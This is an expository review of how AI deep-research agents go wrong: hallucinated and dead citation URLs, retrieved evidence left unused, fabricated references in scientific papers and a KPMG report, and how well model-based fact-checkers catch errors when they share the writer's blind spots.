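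A more direct measure is the share of planned actions that were based on a hallucination. Zhan and colleagues found that it was under 2% for every agent where they could observe it, so hallucinations don't seem to send the research off course very often. They can still end up in the report, as the Space Force claim did, so it makes sense to check early findings. But false content that enters just before writing needs at least as much attention, because few steps remain to catch it.

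Zhan and colleagues also ran the Salesforce agent on 20 questions with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o. The timing of its errors barely changed, and they conclude that the cause lies more in the agent's workflow than in its model. But they compared only when errors occurred and which evidence the agent used, not how often each model made errors. A better model could still make far fewer mistakes, as Hirsch and colleagues suspect.

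### Evidence that the agent found but didn't use

To measure neglect, Zhan and colleagues group the retrieved passages by topic and rank the groups by relevance to the question. Each group that the agent ignored adds a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\text{passages in the group} \times \text{lower-ranked groups that the agent used}}{\text{rank of the group}}$$

If an agent ignores a group of four passages ranked second in relevance but uses five less relevant groups, the penalty is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. If it ignores a group of the same size ranked tenth but uses one less relevant group, the penalty is only 0.4. The neglect score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total, so Grok's score of 0.48 doesn't mean that it ignored 48% of the evidence.

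The agents drew more on what they found early, even when later searches returned more relevant pages. They also seemed to prefer repeated information. Among the most relevant quarter of groups of similar passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. Zhan and colleagues call this a "homogeneity bias", but their counting method could produce the difference. They count a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger group is more likely to be counted. If an agent ignores 84% of single passages, it would ignore both passages in a pair about 70% of the time by chance.

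*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss between retrieval and writing more directly. It gave seven models the same research tools and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, then checked which expected facts appeared in the retrieved material and which reached the report. Across 24 questions, 47% of the facts fully covered in the retrieved material were not fully covered in the report. The models kept 66% to 90% of the facts directly about the topic, but only 16% to 46% of those three links away from it on Wikipedia.

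Much of this is ordinary selection. In the same setup, one model's reports averaged about 1,400 words, which forces them to leave most things out. An omission does more harm when the missing fact would have limited or contradicted the report's conclusion, as in the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found. Neither the neglect score nor the 47% figure separates those omissions from harmless ones.

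## Citations to pages that do not exist

An agent can search the web, read a real page and still cite an address that has never existed. This can happen because the language model often generates the address a few characters at a time, like any other text, instead of having software copy it from the search results.

Suppose the Norvik ferry operator's page has an address ending in "passenger-figures-24". The model will normally copy the address correctly while it is in the text the model is working from. But in a long run, an earlier agent may have condensed the page into a note and dropped the address. The model may then write a plausible ending, such as "passenger-figures-2024", and the link fails. The model may also have found no page at all and made up the address such a page would probably have.

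In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suggest that agents blend patterns from several retrieved pages into one plausible address. They couldn't test this without access to the products' internals. There is better evidence that some addresses don't come from the search tool. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by chatbot users, including logs of the search results. About 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT and Claude cited were missing from those results, compared with 0.4% for Grok and none for DeepSeek. Some of the missing addresses may be real ones that the model remembered from training.

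Developers can prevent this kind of error. WebGPT's browser recorded the source whenever the model quoted a passage, so the model never had to write an address. A current agent could write a reference number and let a program fill in the link. The agent could still pick the wrong number, but the link would lead to a page it had retrieved.

### Dead links and invented links

A link that fails may have worked when the agent cited it. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, revisited 4,795 addresses from ExpertQA, a collection of specialists' questions with cited answers, whose cited evidence dated from 2023. By October 2026, 11.8% of the addresses were dead according to the server's response. The share rises to 16.0% if one also counts those that led to an error message, a placeholder or some other page. An agent that had cited every source correctly would therefore still have a similar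 share of its links fail after three years.

Rao and colleagues distinguish link rot from invented addresses by looking up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. They call an address stale if the archive has a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it has none.

One study reports that 3% to 13% of addresses were hallucinated and 5% to 18% didn't open. It collected more than 220,000 addresses, but those two ranges come from about 23,000, cited by ten models in reports that Du and colleagues had already gathered for DeepResearch Bench.

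| System | Addresses | Don't open | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
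| Four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | 1,421 | 5.4% to 8.8% | 5.4% to 8.8% | 0% |

The two research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses in the pooled data, and the eight simpler search models hallucinated 4.8%. The agents' rate reflects Gemini more than research agents in general, because Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models. Gemini's agent produced about 15 hallucinated addresses per report, and OpenAI's produced one or two.

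Most of the other addresses, 168,021 of them, come from three newer models answering ExpertQA questions. Rao and colleagues took these from the search tools' output, not from the text of the answers, and 8.2% didn't open. They don't say how many of those had archived copies, but link rot is the more likely explanation for addresses that a search tool returned, so even an agent that copies its addresses perfectly will pass on some dead links.

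More recent rates are lower. Using the same categories, Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of cited URLs were hallucinated, both in the donated conversations and in tests of models from 2026. But these were chat answers averaging one to eight citations, so they don't show that agents writing long reports have improved as much.

### What the archive test gets wrong

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds. That seems too strong, because the test can also overcount. The archive is incomplete, as they acknowledge, so a real page that disappeared before anyone saved it counts as hallucinated.

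How much this matters depends on the archive's coverage. Let $h$ be the measured hallucination rate, $s$ the stale rate, and $c$ the share of real but dead pages that the archive has saved. The number of real dead pages is then $s/c$, and the archive has missed $s/c - s$ of them, so the corrected rate is

$$h - s\,\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

If the archive has saved 80% of the dead pages, the estimated rate of invented addresses falls from 13.3% to 12.0% for Gemini's research agent and from 3.5% to about 1.9% for OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate would be zero at 65% coverage, but Gemini's would reach zero only if coverage were as low as 28%. So Gemini's agent very probably invented addresses, while much of the OpenAI figure could be link rot.

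The four GPT models had about 109 dead links between them, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models didn't base their addresses on real search results. That may be right, but one would expect at least a few of the 109 links to point to real pages that were later taken down, so a fault in the lookup is also possible. For example, a tracking tag at the end of an address could prevent it from matching the archived copy.

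The test can count a working page as hallucinated. For the ten models, Rao and colleagues treated most server errors as failures, including timeouts and rate-limit errors. When they reopened a sample of ExpertQA addresses in a real browser, 52% of those with connection errors and 99% of those with rate-limit errors were not dead. Amani and colleagues also found "hallucinated" addresses among those the search engines had returned. Many were probably real pages that the archive had missed.

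An invented address can also pass as live. Zhang requested random made-up addresses on about 1,500 websites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered reported success instead of an error. Even a model that read the pages classified 28 of 172 such responses as ordinary content. If agents' invented addresses were on similar sites, the 13.3% for Gemini would rise to about 15%.

Evaluators can check citations against the agent's own browsing log instead of an archive. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, does this for tasks that require source links, checking that the agent visited each cited page. This method catches invented addresses that happen to open, and it doesn't penalize the agent if a page later disappears. But outside auditors of commercial products rarely have the log.

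### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a tool that a model can call while it writes. The tool requests a URL and reports one of four results: live, dead (a "not found" error, but an archived copy exists), likely hallucinated (the same error and no archived copy), or unknown. The model can then replace a bad URL and check again. They tested this with three models on 435 ExpertQA questions.

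| Model | Don't open, before | Don't open, in final answers | Unknown, of all addresses proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison may not be quite fair. The "before" figures seem to cover everything the search tools returned, about 46 addresses per question for GPT-5.1, while with the tool it proposed only 11. Some of the drop could come from the model choosing better addresses to cite. The final answers also look better than the full set of addresses GPT-5.1 proposed while using the tool, of which 2.4% were dead or likely hallucinated.

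The unknown addresses are a bigger gap. In the browser check, 32% of a sample of unknown addresses opened normally, 57% led to working sites that blocked access, and 11% were dead. If the final answers had the same share of unknown addresses, and 11% of those were dead, the true share of dead links would be between 1.2% and 3%, rather than under 1%. A blocked page might not exist either, since a site that turns away automated visitors may refuse real and invented addresses alike.

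The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. In a preliminary test with the much smaller GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the addresses in the final answers still weren't live. The model called the tool, then proposed the same flagged addresses again. 48 hallucinated addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

Rao and colleagues didn't check whether the replacement pages supported the claims. If a model writes a sentence first and then looks for any working link to cite for it, the repair could turn an error that a reader would spot in seconds into one that takes careful reading to find.

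### Invented references in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They looked for titles that don't exist, not for dead links. They searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, then searched Google Scholar for the ones they hadn't found.

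Zhao and colleagues estimated how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its earlier level and attributed the excess to language models. They didn't label individual references as fake, because formatting errors and obscure sources had left some references unmatched long before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025.

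Subtracting the earlier level matters because automated audits can be badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere. On rechecking against the papers' source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the citations behind the 17% was fabricated. That figure came largely from errors the audit's software made when extracting citations from PDFs. Such errors also occurred before 2023, so they mostly cancel out in the estimate by Zhao and colleagues. Their figure would still be too high if authors now cite more things that the databases don't cover, such as model documentation that looks like a paper.

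Another large audit found far fewer fabricated references. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers, affecting one paper in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In each of the four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by at least 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed ID, so they may have missed invented references without one. The steep rise found in both audits is easier to trust than either total.

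The rise in invented references steepened in mid-2024, months before Google and OpenAI launched their research agents, so those agents can't have started it. Authors could have got invented references from any chatbot. Peer review didn't remove many of them. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions. Some invented references now have their own entries in Google Scholar, where a later search may find them.

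### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found that most of the report's 45 references were wrong. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five were accurate enough to identify a real source and 12 were too vague to trace. The other 28 were garbled versions of real sources, with altered titles and often a wrong author or date.

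The larger problem was what the report claimed about real sources, although the case is sometimes described as one of invented sources. GPTZero judged that 12 of the 33 traceable sources supported the claim they were cited for, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. According to one passage, the Japanese railway company JR East used AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the nearest match for the passage's reference was a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

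GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the Financial Times confirmed several of them with the organizations involved. In *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, which Swissinfo republished, the bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said the claims about it were "not accurate", and Transport for London called those about it "misleading". KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated. AB magazine reports that EY Canada had recalled a report of its own the month before, after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated.

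KPMG hasn't said how the errors arose. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool supplied them whether or not the sources mentioned any. A link checker would not have caught the errors, because the references contained no web addresses.

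## Checking claims against further sources

A claim can be wrong even when its link works, so the claim itself needs checking. Cross-verification means checking it against sources other than the ones it came from, or with a checker other than the agent that wrote it. The checker is usually a language model. A good one can remove most of the unsupported claims in a report, but it also removes some supported ones. It catches far fewer unsupported claims if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

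### The procedure

The checker extracts the claims from a report, chooses which to check, searches for evidence without relying on the report's own citations, and compares what it finds with each claim. It then keeps, qualifies, corrects or deletes the claim.

In a hypothetical report, an agent writes that "the Norvik ferry carried 412,000 passengers in 2024", and a checker runs a new search. If the search finds ticket records showing 214,000 passengers, the checker corrects the number. If it finds a survey that gives 412,000 as the number of journeys, the checker rewords the sentence to refer to journeys. If it finds nothing, the right decision is much less clear, because the agent may have invented the figure or the search may have missed the source.

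*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing research agents, has a model search the web and mark each claim "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". Deleting every "Unknown" claim would remove many obscure but true facts, while keeping them all would let fabrications through. The framework also has the model concentrate on details such as numbers, dates, events and people instead of checking every sentence. This saves money, but a report's main conclusion may contain none of these details, so the checker could skip it.

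A correct verdict also has to change the text, which can be difficult. Zyskind gave six models the same papers and asked whether anyone had already studied a research question. The models judged 92% of the questions to be open when they had to answer yes or no, but only 52% of their ordinary answers said so plainly. Telling the models to state their verdict first raised this to only 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly studied. A template that built the answer from the models' own verdicts raised it to 92%. Rebuilding a passage that fails a check from the verdict therefore seems safer than asking the writer to take the verdict into account.

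### Which errors each check can catch

A checker can re-read the cited page, search for other sources, or ask another model without giving it anything to read.

| Kind of error | Re-reading the cited page | Searching for other sources | Asking another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated URL | Catches it | May find a real page to cite | Unlikely to notice |
| Fabrication | Catches it | Can show whether the claim is true | Catches it only if the claim is false and the model knows the subject |
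| Misattribution | Catches it | Can find the right source | Unlikely to notice, because the claim is often true |
| Faithful citation of a wrong source | Misses it | Catches it if the search finds a better source | Catches it only if the model knows the subject |

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests investment research, includes two real cases. One report said that the British competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited gives 3 November, so re-reading the page is enough to expose the error. Another report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, but cited a page that never existed. A checker that only re-read citations would have rejected this true claim, but a search would have found a real source for it.

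The choice of sources to check a report against is separate from the choice of model to check it. The model that wrote the report can search for new sources, and a different model can re-read the original ones. New sources help when the original ones were wrong or incomplete. If the first model misread its sources, it helps to use a different model.

### Early methods

Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023) had a model fact-check its own answer. The model drafted the answer, wrote questions that would test the draft's facts, answered those questions separately and then revised the draft. This can work because a model may get a fact wrong in the middle of a long answer but right when asked about it directly. The method can't correct errors about facts the model never learned.

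SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) added web search. It splits an answer into atomic facts, runs a series of Google searches for each one and judges support from the snippets in the results. This suits simple facts such as a birth date better than research reports because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a document, with no single passage stating the claim.

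### DeepFact-Eval

Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, a checker that looks further into each document. It first reads the whole report to learn what a claim refers to. It then writes several broad search queries, and a language model summarizes the documents that Google returns.

A summary may leave out a detail the claim depends on, so the agent next asks specific questions about each document. For example, if a claim says that a treatment worked in people over 65, the summary might omit the patients' ages, and the agent would need to ask how old they were. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, the agent searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict with its reasons.

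DeepFact-Eval classified 83.4% of claims correctly on Huang and colleagues' own benchmark. It scored 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE and 14.3 points higher than GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that they adapted to check claims. All the checkers below except the last ran on GPT-4.1. The share of unsupported claims caught is an estimate calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

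| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Good claims wrongly flagged | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 75% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, 5 claims at a time | 77.9% | 61% | 12% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, 10 claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | Not given |

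SAFE caught slightly more unsupported claims than DeepFact-Eval did on the same model, but it also rejected most of the supported claims, because it tends to label a claim unsupported whenever its search fails. A little over 60% of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have been more accurate than using SAFE. GPT Researcher came close to approving everything, because it often accepted a source that was merely on the same topic as the claim.

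Checking a 300-claim report would cost about $350 one claim at a time, or $63 in groups of ten. Grouping raises the share of unsupported claims that the checker misses from about 25% to 44%, which accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe the loss as minor, but it seems large if the purpose is to catch errors.

The benchmark may also favor DeepFact-Eval, which served as the challenger in two of the three rounds in which experts revised the labels, so some labels reflect its arguments. On two older collections, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time (SciFact) and 82.0% of the time (Factcheck-Bench). Huang and colleagues then reviewed only the disagreements, which could raise these scores but not lower them, and put its accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%.

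### What checking does to a report

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones, rates close to those DeepFact-Eval achieved on GPT-5. It flags 16 unsupported claims and 8 supported ones. If the system deletes everything flagged, 76 claims remain, 4 of them unsupported. The share of unsupported claims falls from 20% to 5.3%, and the report loses 8 supported claims.

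A third of the flagged claims are good, so it makes sense to recheck them before deleting any. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which measures errors in AI-written papers, uses a second agent to re-examine every claim the first model marked as contradicting the source. In the example, the second agent would examine only the 24 flagged claims instead of all 100, so it would miss the 4 bad claims that the first checker passed.

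The share of wrong answers a reviewer catches means little without the share of right answers it rejects. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and several models then reviewed the solutions. Gemini caught 85% of its own wrong answers but also rejected 35% of its right ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b caught 56% of the wrong answers and rejected 2% of the right ones.

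If those rates applied to the 100-claim report, Gemini's review would leave 55 claims, 3 of them bad (5.5%), and discard 28 good ones. The review by gpt-oss-20b would leave 87 claims, about 9 of them bad (10%), and discard only 2 good ones. Someone who needs a few safe facts might prefer the first report, but the second is probably better for a broad survey.

Tanveer had Gemini revise the rejected answers instead of deleting them. Accuracy rose from 52% to 64% after reviews by gpt-oss-20b, and to 58% after Gemini's own reviews, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Gemini wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, then left 15 of them unchanged and made the other three wrong. The reviews also raised the average number of tokens per problem from 668 to 2,207 with Gemini as the reviewer and 3,511 with gpt-oss-20b. A much weaker reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, doubled the number of tokens without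 changing any answers.

The wording of the prompt also affects how many errors a model catches. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for missing steps in chains of reasoning. They found 31% of them with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, and the false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. A prompt specifically about missing steps raised the catch rate to 90%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 50%. A published catch rate therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt should measure it again.

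### Checkers inside research agents

Anthropic's citation agent only attaches sources to a finished report, and the company hasn't given before-and-after error rates for it. Microsoft's research agent, Researcher, has a fuller review step. After GPT writes the report, Claude reviews and improves it before the user sees it.

The feature, called Critique, is meant to tie every key claim to a reliable source with a precise citation. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post (gauravanand, 2026), reports that Critique raised factual accuracy by 2.58 points over the single-model version on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. The gain is statistically significant but modest. The post gives no result for GPT reviewing its own drafts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using a second developer's model.

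Several research systems from 2026 check findings during the research. *PANINI-DR* (2026) splits a question into subquestions and checks each answer as soon as an agent proposes it. Ordinary software first checks that the answer is of the right type and has evidence attached. A verifier agent then decides whether the cited passages support the answer and rule out plausible alternatives. For example, if the question is who was president when a treaty was signed, "Ronald Reagan" fails unless the evidence shows that Reagan was in office on that date. If an answer fails, the agent that proposed it receives the reasons and can try again a limited number of times.

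*VeriTrace* (2026) similarly compares each answer with quotations from its sources and corrects it if necessary before storing it as evidence. In *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026), a verifier also reviews the research plan and the final text.

Early checks can stop an error before other agents build on it. But they mostly re-read evidence the agent already has, so they won't reveal that a source is wrong. They may also come too soon, since most of the errors in Nvidia's AI-Q started when the orchestrator wrote the report, after a check on the findings would have ended.

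*KAPPA* (2026) checks proofs in statistics papers. As a final check, one of its agents compares each report with the records of the work behind it. This agent found between 9 and 25 errors in each of six reports, including one or two major ones, such as a suggested correction that no reviewer had proposed. It also found a claim that a report had already passed the fact check.

*ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes and checks scientific papers, was tested on errors that its developers planted. Its citation checker flagged every citation they had switched to the wrong paper, with no false alarms, and its claim checker flagged every claim they had stretched beyond the evidence, with two false alarms. Because the system didn't make these errors itself, the test provides little evidence about how well it catches errors that its writer and checkers might share.

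Zyskind's study comes closest to measuring error rates before and after checking. Models described how fully certain papers answered a research question, then rechecked their own descriptions in new sessions, nearly always with the papers' full text. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims that a paper answered the question completely or almost completely, and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

Those totals come from questions that Zyskind had altered, and the wrong and correct claims came from different sets of questions. On questions from newly accepted papers, with the same reading list for every model, 26 of 38 such claims were wrong. Rechecking left 14 claims, 5 of them wrong. This cut the error rate from 68% to 36%, but the models also threw out 3 of the 12 correct claims. These numbers are small, and the reference grader was GPT-6 Astra, one of the six models tested, so it would miss any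 mistake it shared with the others.

Even so, this is fairly good evidence that a model can correct many of its own errors about sources. In the recheck, the model had to answer only one narrow question about one paper, whereas for the original answer it had to describe many papers at once.

More elaborate procedures don't always do better. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) had an advocate, a skeptic and an arbitrator, all running on the same model, debate scientific claims. Every supported claim also needed a word-for-word quotation from a paper's abstract. The hallucination rate was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% when the model criticized its own work, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The quotations were only 120 characters long, so some sound claims may have failed the automatic test in both versions.

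### When the checker makes the writer's mistakes

In the 100-claim example, suppose half of the 20 bad claims come from mistakes the checker shares with the writer. Both may have learned the same falsehood in training, or the same search engine may have led them to the same misleading page. The checker passes all 10 of those claims and catches 8 of the other 10, so its catch rate is 40% instead of 80%. It still wrongly flags 8 good claims, so the report keeps 84 claims, of which 12 (14.3%) are bad.

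A second checker with the same blind spots as the first hardly helps. It can catch only 2 of the 12 remaining bad claims, because the other 10 fall in those blind spots, and it will probably miss one of the 2 now and then. It will also delete about 7 more good claims, so the share of bad ones stays at roughly 14%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

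Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. A question may also have one especially tempting wrong option, but then the worry about checkers remains, because a tempting falsehood on the web could fool both models too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something closer to citation checking. Nine models from seven families judged whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using

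$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many judges with this correlation one adds, the number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Accuracy was low partly because many of the chosen items divided human readers too. Most citation checks are probably easier, but a unanimous panel is still much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

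Models also tend to prefer their own output when they act as judges, though much of this may not be favoritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies, but also compared how often a judge voted for its own answer to a question it had answered badly with how often it voted for an equally bad answer by another model. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when the answer was another model's. The judges were mostly unsure about questions they couldn't answer well. When fact-checking, such a judge may still accept a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it.

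Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They tested six small models on questions about medical images, hiding the source of each answer. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it. Repeated mistakes seem a better explanation than bias toward their own answers, because a model that answered the question again without seeing its first answer made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time.

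Stronger models may make this problem worse. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checkers catch fewer errors when a stronger model made them. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, but a strong model's mistakes tend to be consistent with the text around them. A catch rate measured on an older model could therefore overstate how many of its successor's errors a checker would catch.

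### Making the checker more independent

The most obvious remedy is a checker from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on mathematics, puzzles and exam questions. It measured how much the share of correct answers rises when only the answers the checker accepts are kept. In the 100-claim example, that gain is 14.7 points with the first checker, from 80% to 94.7%, but only 5.7 points with the checker that shares the writer's mistakes.

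Lu and colleagues found that the gain was usually largest when the writer and checker came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Tanveer's results are consistent with this, but gpt-oss-20b may differ from Gemini in mathematical ability as well as family, so that experiment can't separate the two effects. The results from Kim and Kohli suggest that using a checker from a different family will help, but won't make it fully independent.

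It takes less work to have the same model check the text in a new session, where it can't see the reasoning behind the draft. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 items, which included code, documents and scripts. Review in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which isn't significantly worse, and reviewing twice there scored 21.7%. All of these scores are poor. A new session removes the influence of the earlier reasoning but doesn't correct the model's mistaken beliefs.

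Asking a narrower question may work better. Jin and colleagues had a model produce a rival answer and identify the detail in the image that would decide between the two. A new session then looked only for that detail, without seeing either answer. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also kept the check separate from the original answer. For the Norvik ferry, a checker could ask what the source counts and what total it gives, rather than whether 412,000 is right.

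These checks don't help if the checker sees only the evidence that misled the writer. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that reviewer agents often work from the same record as the writer, so they confirm that the report is consistent but miss errors made earlier. The agent that refines finished reports in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) runs new searches, but it uses the same model and search environment as the writer. A different search engine would presumably make the check more independent, but the experiments on shared errors described here varied the models, not the search engine.

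Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents keep an evidence trail linking each claim to the exact passages that support or contradict it, so that a person could inspect the evidence without repeating the research. They also suggest measuring how many claims have such a trail, whether the passages support the claims, whether conflicts are visible and how much effort an audit takes. They haven't tested whether their proposal reduces errors.

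One small example of such a trail comes from *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026). Every claim with a number in a set of published criteria had to match a word-for-word quotation, and software blocked publication until it did. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, although the writer had read the papers and wasn't working to a deadline. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence.

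An evidence trail also makes human audits more practical. A person can't recheck every claim in a long report, but can check a random sample of those the checker kept. If 12 of the 84 remaining claims are bad, a sample of 20 will contain about 3 on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. With the better checker, which leaves 4 bad claims among 76, the average is about 1. The auditor still has to recognize the bad claims, and the specialists in the DeepFact labeling study were much better at this when they had an agent's argument to judge.

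## When several sources repeat one origin

Searching for further sources can expose an error that re-reading the cited page would miss, but only if the new sources got their information somewhere else. Suppose a checker tries to confirm that the Norvik ferry carried 412,000 passengers and finds the number in two newspapers and a travel guide. If all three took it from the operator's press release, they repeat the operator's count and don't independently confirm it.

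An evidence root is the original act of reporting, measurement or data collection behind a source's support for a claim. The operator's count is the evidence root of all four pages. Citations that look independent but share a root give false corroboration. This was already common on the web before language models. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across many sites.

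### What another report adds

Bayes' rule shows how much a set of reports should change the odds that a claim is true:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{claim is false})}.$$

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report backs a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. One supporting report raises the odds to 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Three independent supporting reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%.

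Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the reports' errors are independent. If the second and third reports copy the first, they will agree with it whether the claim is true or false. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

A reader usually doesn't know which case applies. If there is a one-third chance that all three reports are copies of one, and otherwise they are independent, the odds become

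$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}(0.8) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.8)^3}{\tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.2)^3} = \frac{0.608}{0.072} \approx 8.4.$$

A fairly small chance of copying removes most of the value of the extra reports. Adding more of them doesn't help either:

| Agreeing reports | Odds if independent | Odds if all are copies | Odds with a one-third chance of copying | Updated chance that they are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
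| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 7.4 | 42% |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 8.4 | 49% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4 | 7.3 | 60% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 4 | 5.1 | 82% |

The odds peak at three reports and then fall back towards 4 to 1. If ten independent reporters each back a true claim 80% of the time, all ten will back it only 11% of the time. Copies always agree, so the more reports agree without exception, the more likely copying becomes.

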